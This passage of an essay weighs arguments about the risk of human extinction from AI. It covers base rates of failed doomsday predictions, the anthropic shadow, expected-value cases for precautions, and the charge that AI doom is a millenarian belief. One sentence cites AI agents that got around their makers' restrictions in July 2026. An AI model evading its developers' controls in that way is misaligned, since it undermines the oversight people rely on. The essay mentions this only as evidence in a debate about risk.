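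A low prior also needs a defence. One could argue that people have invented at least a thousand important technologies, that none has wiped out humanity, and that Laplace's rule therefore gives the next one about a 0.1 percent chance of doing so. Yudkowsky would reply that practically none of those technologies could make its own plans. Someone who accepts that objection might still start well below 5 percent, but could not get that figure just by counting inventions.

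The arithmetic is also a problem for Yudkowsky. Someone who goes from 5 percent to 95 percent confidence that the danger is real has moved from odds of 1:19 to 19:1. That requires evidence 361 times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not, and the alarm in the example supplies only a factor of three. Starting from 0.1 percent, reaching 95 percent requires a factor of about 19,000. In either case, the rest has to come from what people know about AI itself.

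### Disasters that leave no witnesses

A more unusual objection to counting past scares is that the count is subject to an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only survivors can look back. If a warning of human extinction came true, nobody would be left to record it, so every list of such warnings that anyone reads will contain only failures.

Bostrom (2002) argues in *Existential Risks* that life's long survival on Earth gives us no reason to expect it to continue. Even if life died out on the vast majority of Earth-like planets before intelligence evolved, intelligent creatures would still find themselves on one of the few lucky planets, looking back on billions of years without a fatal disaster.

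*Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* applies this to prophecies, and suggests that for all we know, doomsday preachers "may be great at their job". It replied to Ryan Briggs, who had argued that predictions of AI doom resemble the many failed religious prophecies.

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) calculates how large the bias could be. Sandberg is the Extropian who debated Yudkowsky in January 2026, so this argument against relying on past survival comes partly from one of the veterans. Suppose a thousand inhabited planets each have a 50 percent chance of an enormous volcanic eruption, and that people survive only one eruption in ten. About 500 planets have an eruption, and 50 of those still have people afterwards. Together with the 500 planets that had no eruption, that leaves 550 inhabited planets, and only 50 of them, or about 9 percent, have an eruption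 in their past. Inhabitants who took 9 percent as the risk would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5.

In symbols, let P be the chance of an eruption and Q the chance of surviving one. The share of inhabited planets with an eruption in their past is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

As Q gets smaller, this share shrinks towards zero, whatever the true risk is. Ćirković and his co-authors call the hidden part of history the anthropic shadow. They conclude that if an event would certainly kill everyone, people should have no confidence in estimates of its probability based on the historical record.

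Ćirković and colleagues apply this to a real technology scare, the fear that particle accelerators might set off a process that would destroy the Earth. The physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees answered in 1983 that cosmic rays with far more energy had been hitting the Earth and the Moon for 4.5 billion years without doing so. Ćirković and colleagues object that nobody would be here to discuss it if the Earth had been destroyed. They don't think accelerators are especially dangerous, but they prefer a calculation by Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark, who used the ages of planets to estimate that natural disasters of this kind happen less than once in a billion years.

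The philosopher Teruji Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that the shadow makes essentially no difference to estimates of risk. He accepts that survivors will, on average, have seen fewer eruptions than the true risk would suggest. But their survival is also evidence that the risk is low, and he shows that the two effects cancel out.

Suppose instead that planets differ in risk. A thousand are safe, with a 1 percent chance of a fatal eruption in each era, and another thousand are dangerous, with a 50 percent chance. After ten eras, about 904 of the safe planets still have people, but only about one of the dangerous planets does. Every survivor looks back on ten quiet eras and could not have seen anything else, yet nearly all of them are right to think they live on a safe planet. In the earlier example every planet had the same risk, so the survivors had nothing to learn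 from their record.

In Thomas's own example, Jack lives on Earth and Jill lives on Mars, where there is no risk of extinction. Jill studies the Earth's past. She could have found a dead planet, so when she sees that life has survived for a very long time, she sensibly concludes that fatal eruptions are rare. Jack couldn't have found a dead planet, but he knows everything about the Earth that Jill knows. Thomas sees no reason for Jack to draw a different conclusion merely because he is Jack.

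One reader of *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* had raised much the same objection with a coin. Someone tosses a biased coin hundreds of times, and each time it lands heads, he might paint a blue tile red. If the tile is still blue at the end, there were probably fewer heads than usual. But once he has counted the heads, he learns nothing more about the coin from the tile's colour. The essayist replied that a person can see a red tile but can't see his own extinction. *Against Anthropic Shadow* also rejects the effect, though it describes its conclusion as extremely uncertain.

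Thomas's argument seems stronger than his opponents'. He admits that it depends on a contested question about when a person's confidence should match the known chances, but his opponents need an answer to that question too. If he is right, the failure of every past prophecy of extinction counts as evidence after all.

The anthropic shadow is a weak objection to the veterans' main examples, because people would have survived to record those disasters. A famine that killed hundreds of millions of people in the 1970s would have left billions alive, and so would a general failure of computers in January 2000, so we can tell that those forecasts failed. Only the prophecies of total destruction, such as grey goo and the religious ones, could have come true without leaving anyone to record it.

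But a long period of survival is evidence only about dangers that were present at the time, such as volcanoes. In a simple model that Thomas discusses, humanity's survival for about 200,000 years supports a natural extinction rate of one in 100 million a year about a million times more strongly than a rate of seven in 100,000. The model deliberately leaves out dangers that people create, and Bostrom thinks none of those could have ended humanity until the middle of the 20th century. Thomas's argument therefore restores the value of the historical record, but the record is still weak evidence about AI because people have never shared the planet with a superintelligence.

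### Acting on a small probability

Governments have to decide what to do even if nobody can settle the probability. Before physicists tested the first atomic bomb in 1945, some worried it might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know this was impossible, but Bostrom still counts it as a real risk at the time, because a risk depends on what people know when they have to decide. In hindsight it was a false alarm, but nobody thinks the few physicists who checked it wasted their time.

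In 2002 Bostrom gave his subjective opinion that it would be misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25 percent. He defined such a disaster as extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, from any cause. He ranked the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first among the likely causes of extinction and a badly programmed superintelligence fourth, and he wanted superintelligence early because it could help with the other dangers. Sceptics can reasonably treat his 25 percent with caution, but his claim that a chance of about 1 percent would still deserve very serious attention doesn't depend on his forecasting.

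A precaution is worth taking if it is expected to prevent more loss than it causes. Suppose a measure cuts the risk of extinction from AI by a tenth, from 1 percent to 0.9 percent. With 8.2 billion people alive, that saves 8.2 million lives on average. The loss it causes is again the deaths that occur during the delay, about 100,000 a day if AI would end all deaths from ageing as soon as it arrived.

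| Chance of extinction without the measure | Lives saved on average | Longest delay worth accepting |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 164 million | About four and a half years |
| 3% | 25 million | About eight months |
| 1% | 8.2 million | About twelve weeks |
| 0.1% | 820,000 | About eight days |

A sceptic who lowers her estimate from 20 percent to 1 percent because of past scares should therefore become much less willing to accept delay. But if AI had only a one in ten chance of curing ageing, every delay in the table would be ten times as long.

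Many precautions would cause little delay. Suppose that inspections and better security cost 10 billion dollars and cut a 1 percent risk of human extinction by a tenth. That is about 1,200 dollars per expected life saved, whereas rich countries often spend millions of dollars per life saved on road safety. A small probability can therefore justify inspections without justifying a twenty-year ban.

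The calculation changes if the precaution is itself dangerous. Bostrom argued that states should be ready, as a last resort, to use force against a country that develops a sufficiently dangerous technology without proper controls. But his list of existential risks also includes a misguided world government that permanently stops technological progress and a repressive regime that rules the whole world. If a ban lowered the risk from AI by two percentage points but raised the risk from war or permanent tyranny by three, it would make things worse. The calculation therefore has to include both the worldwide authoritarian rule that More warned about and the AI risk that Yudkowsky warned about, though nobody has measured the probability of either.

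The table counts only people alive now. Bostrom thinks reducing existential risk should be a dominant aim for anyone who acts out of concern for humanity as a whole, because extinction would also prevent all future generations. Counting those generations can make the loss from almost any delay look small. He acknowledges More's side of the question, writing that if what matters most is that people alive today get to share in a much better future, even a smooth transition that takes eighty years would count as a disaster for them. He leaves open whether one should see it that way.

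In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) argues that calculations about the distant future often come out far too high. One mistake is to treat temporary protection as permanent, another concerns how populations change, and a third is to ignore the other dangers that would remain. If humanity faced a 20 percent risk of extinction in every later century, for example, surviving AI would gain it only about four more centuries on average, compared with about a thousand if the risk were 0.1 percent. Preventing any one disaster therefore saves less of the future if the world is dangerous in many other ways. Thorstad concludes that the corrected value may be low enough to threaten the moral case for giving these risks priority. Even so, any estimate would have to count the deaths of everyone now alive.

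More accused Joy in 2000 of reasoning like Pascal, and the same objection applies to this kind of calculation. If a large enough loss can make up for any probability, however small, anybody can justify any demand by describing a terrible enough disaster. Suppose a stranger claims that the universe will end unless you give him your wallet. By this reasoning you would have to hand it over, because you can't prove him wrong and the loss of the universe would be far worse.

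One reply is that 1 percent isn't too small to act on, since people insure their houses against fires that are much less likely. The table also uses no infinite or astronomical numbers. Another reply is that evidence has to favour one action over its opposite. The universe is just as likely to end if you do hand over your wallet, so the two possibilities cancel out. With AI, at least some observations favour caution, such as the agents that got around their makers' restrictions in July 2026, although the veterans think the dangers of a ban outweigh them.

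The objection is still strong against someone who puts the risk at one in a billion and then multiplies it by trillions of people who may never be born. Nobody can tell one in a billion from one in a trillion in a question like this, so the answer would depend almost entirely on a guess. The objection is much weaker against someone who thinks the risk is 3 percent and wants inspections. Yudkowsky doesn't need to multiply a tiny probability by a huge population, because he thinks the probability is high.

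## Whether AI doom is a millenarian belief, and whether that matters

Critics of AI doom often call it a religious belief in scientific language. On this view, Yudkowsky expects a machine to end the world for much the same emotional reasons that earlier believers expected God to end it. This argument differs from the one about failed scares because it concerns why people believe a warning, not how often such warnings come true. It is also risky for the Extropians to make, because they hope technology will end ageing and death, and their own critics call that hope religious.

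### What makes a belief millenarian

The word "millenarian" comes from the Latin for a thousand years, the length of Christ's reign on earth in the Book of Revelation. Scholars now use it for any movement, religious or not, that expects an imminent and total transformation of the world. In *The Pursuit of the Millennium* (1957), the historian Norman Cohn wrote that medieval sects of this kind expected supernatural help to make life on earth perfect, and expected the faithful to enjoy this salvation together and soon.

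Besides imminence and totality, critics usually look for a small group that thinks it alone understands what is coming, and for predicted dates that slip. The Millerites had all of these marks. William Miller, a farmer in New York State, calculated from the Book of Daniel that Christ would return by March 1844. When March passed, his followers settled on 22 October. When that day also passed, many gave up, but others decided that the date was right and that the event had taken place in heaven.

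AI doom is certainly total. It is imminent in a looser sense, since Yudkowsky thinks the end could come within years but mostly avoids naming a date. People who accept his argument tend to think most of the world has failed to understand it, though the same is true of anyone with an unpopular opinion.

Yudkowsky's prediction lacks the salvation that millenarian beliefs promise. Cohn's sects expected a perfect world, while Yudkowsky expects one with no people in it. Such a bleak ending is unusual even in mythology. In the Norse story of Ragnarok, the gods lose and the earth is destroyed, but a new earth rises and a few survivors live on it in peace. Poor peasants might understandably want to believe in a disaster that would reward them, but it is harder to see the comfort in one that kills the believer and his children. He may still enjoy feeling important or belonging to a group.

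### Four ways to misjudge a danger

The sociologist James Hughes is himself a transhumanist, and he thinks these beliefs are too common for anyone to be sure of escaping them. Hughes (2008), in *Millennial tendencies in responses to apocalyptic threats*, traces them through Christianity, Islam, Buddhism, communism and fascism. The chapter appeared in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book by people who take such risks seriously. It borrows three types from Christian theology, which differ in what people have to do:

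- Premillennialists think that things will get much worse before God rescues the faithful, and that nobody can change the timetable. Marxists who thought capitalism would inevitably impoverish the workers until they revolted held a secular version.
- Postmillennialists think people have to build the better world themselves. Some campaigners against slavery and alcohol believed this.
- Amillennialists think the transformation has already happened or is under way. Members of the Oneida Community, founded in New York State in 1848, believed that Christ had returned in AD 70, so they gave up monogamy and private property.

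Someone who waits for superintelligence to solve every problem resembles a premillennialist. The young Yudkowsky was closer to a postmillennialist, because he thought somebody had to build the superintelligence.

Hughes then describes four distortions of judgment. Applied to AI, they might look like this:

| Distortion | The mistake | A possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Utopian | Assuming that all will turn out well | Expecting superintelligence to cure every disease and ignoring what could go wrong |
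| Apocalyptic | Assuming that all will end badly | Treating every new AI model as a sign of the end |
| Fatalist | Thinking that nothing people do will matter | Declaring that nobody could ever slow AI down |
| Messianic | Thinking that one person or group must save the world | Relying on a few programmers to build a safe machine before anyone else builds a dangerous one |

All four lead people to underestimate ordinary politics. Impatience with politics can also make people willing to accept a dictator or use violence. Hughes cites Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, and the Unabomber, who mailed bombs to people he blamed for modern technology. He recommends regulating whole fields instead of treating particular scientists as villains.

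He thinks the emotions can be useful, and that fear of the millennium helped persuade governments and companies to repair their computers before 2000. But he also thinks exaggerated fear of bioterrorism may have diverted American money from ordinary infectious diseases, which were more likely to kill people. Even when a danger is real, this way of thinking can lead people to focus on the wrong part of it.

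### From the Singularity to AI doom

The Extropians made the charge of millenarianism against excessive hope before anyone made it against AI doom. In a February 2002 exchange with Kurzweil about the Singularity, published on Kurzweil's website, Max More worried about "passive singularitarians" who would wait for it as some Christians wait for the Rapture. Someone who thinks paradise will arrive by itself has little reason to work for it or to guard against accidents.

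Hughes took a similar complaint to the Singularity Summit in San Francisco five years later. In his talk, *Waiting for the Great Leap…Forward?* (Hughes, 2007), he said that people who looked forward to the Singularity would admit that it might be a catastrophe and then insist on going full speed ahead, assuming that someone would make the machine friendly. He ridiculed the idea that "three guys in their shorts in some AI computer lab" would solve all the world's problems. His targets included the project of Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. At that time, critics inside the transhumanist movement thought this circle was too hopeful.

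In June 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that the "AI risk cult" had "all the hallmarks of a millenarian apocalypse cult". His essay "Why AI Will Save the World", published by his venture capital firm a16z, traces the fear of our own inventions back to the Greek myth of Prometheus. Andreessen sides with the veterans on this question but is not one of them, and his firm makes money from AI.

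He supported the comparison by copying out a definition of millenarianism and inserting AI in brackets. Where the definition has a new, purified world following the disaster, he put a world in which AI is banned. But a ban would leave the world much as it is, and Yudkowsky wants to prevent the kind of total transformation that Miller's followers longed for.

That spring, Max More had come close to calling AI doom a religion when he said that people like to fantasise about the apocalypse, but Cannon does not report that he made the claim outright.

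### What outside scholars found

The anthropologist Beth Singler studied hope and fear about AI by observing the people who felt them. She attended a two-day transhumanist conference at a British university, with up to 60 attendees and about four men for every woman. She also read discussions on LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded, without taking part.

At the conference, speakers wanted to use technology to end suffering, and one told the audience that writing academic articles was not enough. Singler thought their search for an ultimate rule of ethics sounded like a discussion of God, but when she said so in a small group, the members strongly denied it. During the conference, the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. One speaker was pleased because he had won a bet on when this would happen. Someone who had watched a game wrote "NOW I'm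 scared" online.

Singler's main example of despair is Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment a LessWrong member posted in 2010. In it, a future superintelligence wants to do as much good as possible, and therefore punishes everyone who knew it might exist but did not help to build it. The punishment might be eternal, because the machine could torture simulated copies of people who had died. Yudkowsky banned the subject from the forum and said the post had caused some readers psychological damage. Singler compares the idea to Pascal's Wager, and some members of the forum said they had heard much the same thing at Sunday school.

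This is good evidence that people who reject religion can reinvent parts of it. About 84 percent of those who answered a question about religion in a 2016 survey of the forum had no religious beliefs. But the Basilisk is a poor guide to AI doom, because it threatens people who don't build the machine, while Yudkowsky tells people not to build it. Singler also studied what the predictions meant to people, not whether they were true. And one conference and one forum can't show how common such feelings are among AI researchers.

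*The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026), a Social Science Research Council essay based on reading and interpretation rather than fieldwork, describes six stages in millenarian stories: a corrupt world, a prophecy, a time of suffering, a threat to humanity's survival, a rescue and a utopia. In the AI version, the human body is imperfect, technology promises to free us from it, people lose their jobs, a superintelligence threatens everyone, a brilliant researcher makes it safe, and an age of abundance follows. Thelot concludes that the similarity makes the warnings less important for policy and more interesting as an expression of ancient anxieties.

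The six stages combine the beliefs of two groups. The promise of freedom from the body comes mainly from optimists such as Kurzweil, while warnings about human survival come mainly from people who fear AI. Hardly anyone who thinks AI will probably kill everybody also expects a researcher to save us at the last moment.

The millenarian pattern also fits warnings that were true. The story of CFCs has a prophecy, a threat and a rescue, but dismissing Molina and Rowland for that reason would have been a serious mistake.

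The psychologist Matthew Billet and his colleagues surveyed 1,409 Americans and found that nearly a third thought the world would end in their lifetime, Columbia Gorge News reports. According to UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*, such beliefs strongly influence how people respond to global threats. Billet told DW that people who think they have a personal part to play and expect a utopia afterwards can tolerate dangers that distress others.

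So many people hold millenarian beliefs that some of those who fear AI are bound to hold them too. To show that the beliefs cause the fear, a researcher would have to find that the beliefs are more common among people who fear AI than among equally well-informed people who don't. Even then, the fear might have come first. Billet's remark about utopia also describes Kurzweil's admirers better than Yudkowsky's.

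### Where a belief comes from

The millenarian charge is right that people can believe things about AI for reasons other than evidence. Hughes admitted this about himself in his 2007 talk, saying "I just believe it" about machines matching human intelligence. He said he had probably expected this since he was twelve and had no clever calculation to prove it.

A belief with an emotional origin is dangerous because new evidence may not change it. A slipping date can be a sign of this problem. Yudkowsky's old forecast that nanotechnology would destroy humanity by 2010 counts against him as a forecaster. But a new date is not always an excuse. An engineer who says a bridge will need repairs in 2030, then changes this to 2035 after inspecting the steel, is learning from evidence. The Millerites who decided that Christ's return had taken place in heaven, however, made their belief impossible to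 check. Anyone who forecasts an AI disaster should therefore say in advance what would change their mind.

None of this shows that a warning is false. Rejecting a claim because of how someone came to believe it is the genetic fallacy. A man who fears a flood because he dreamed about one still needs to leave the house if the river is rising. *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"* argues that people's emotions don't affect whether a claim about existential risk is true. It adds that emotions strongly affect whether people act on the risk, and so they matter most when the danger is real.

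Nuclear war is the clearest counterexample to the charge. It could come suddenly and destroy civilisation, and believers have often connected it with the Book of Revelation. In October 1962 American ships dropped practice depth charges on a Soviet submarine without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Hughes calls the apocalyptic anxiety of that time "entirely warranted".

In his talk, he used nuclear war to separate reasonable worry from millenarian thinking. Someone who is always certain that the bombs will fall has a psychological problem, but someone who thinks they might, and works for arms control, is taking a real danger seriously. By this standard, the people who signed the one-sentence statement of May 2023 were not millenarian. Forecasters who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5 or 10 percent and ask for inspections are not millenarian either, whereas Miller told his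 followers that Christ was certain to return.

Yudkowsky is a harder case because he is nearly certain of disaster if someone builds a superintelligence. He has also sounded like a fatalist. In a post dated 1 April 2022, which many readers took seriously despite the date, he wrote that humanity would not solve the problem and should try to die with more dignity. But a year later, in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, he said that the sensible reaction of people outside the industry had given him "a tiny flash of hope", and he proposed an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs. This would require governments to act together, which Hughes thinks millenarians neglect. Yudkowsky's willingness to bomb a data centre is closer to what Hughes feared, though he wants states to enforce an agreement and does not want private citizens to attack anyone.

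### The same charge against the Extropians

In one respect, the Extropian hope fits Cohn's description better than AI doom does, because it includes salvation. Many Extropians have expected technology to end ageing, death and scarcity on earth, perhaps within their own lifetimes. Some have arranged for the cryonics company Alcor, which More used to run, to freeze them after death in case someone can revive them later. In *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-Millennial Imagination, 1626–2030*, Hughes calls transhumanism a modern expression of ancient hopes that people once pursued through religion and magical medicine.

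The predicted dates also fit the millenarian pattern. The technology writer Kevin Kelly noticed that people who predict that machines could let them escape death usually expect this to happen within their lifetimes. In 1993 the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years. He died in March 2024, a year after that deadline. Kurzweil expects the Singularity in 2045, when he would be 97.

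In *The Singularity Cult*, the science journalist Horgan (2025) recalls debating Kurzweil before hundreds of "true believers" in 2008 and telling them that scientists had made little or no progress against cancer. He was too pessimistic, since American cancer death rates had been falling since the early 1990s, but he was right that fast computers had not sped up every other science. Truthdig's *The Endgame of Edgelord Eschatology* goes further and compares Silicon Valley futurists to the American Christians whose beliefs about the end times influence policy in the Middle East.

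More has a partial defence. He has long said that he wants continual improvement, not a perfect final state, and he rejects a sudden Singularity. His complaint about passive believers shows that he saw the danger in his own movement. But his argument that about 100,000 people die for each day of delay also depends on the hope that technology will save us from death, and it makes the matter as urgent as Yudkowsky does. If urgency and a hope of rescue are enough to discredit a view, they discredit More's too.

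Some people accept the comparison and keep their views about AI risk. Cannon, a Mormon transhumanist, once wrote a story about the future in which a malicious superintelligence threatens humanity just before the return of Christ. He thinks Yudkowsky is generally right about the size of the risk, but shares More's doubts about a moratorium. His proposal to spread power more widely has to be judged on whether it would work, which his theology doesn't settle.

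### Trusting the messenger

The charge matters most to people who cannot examine the evidence themselves. A patient who knows that her doctor sees cancer everywhere should ask for a scan before she agrees to an operation. His opinion is less informative because he would have suspected cancer anyway, but his temperament doesn't affect the scan. Likewise, someone who believes in AI doom mainly because Yudkowsky is sure of it should become less confident on learning about his past predictions, but someone who relies on METR's records of how AI agents behaved has much less reason to change her mind.

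It is hard to say how large the discount should be. *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, a student paper, expresses 95 percent confidence that predictions of an AI apocalypse resemble religious stories and that this should count against them to some degree, but uncertainty about how much. The student also admits to a personal distrust of anything that looks religious, and such a temperament can affect how large a discount a critic applies.

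The discount also has to be worked out separately for each person. Geoffrey Hinton did not come to his fears through the Extropians' mailing list. He spent decades building the methods behind modern AI and thought machines more intelligent than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. In 2023 he said recent progress had changed his mind, and he left Google to speak freely about the danger. He may be wrong, but he acquired this fear at 75, so a lifelong habit of expecting the end of the world is a poor explanation for it.
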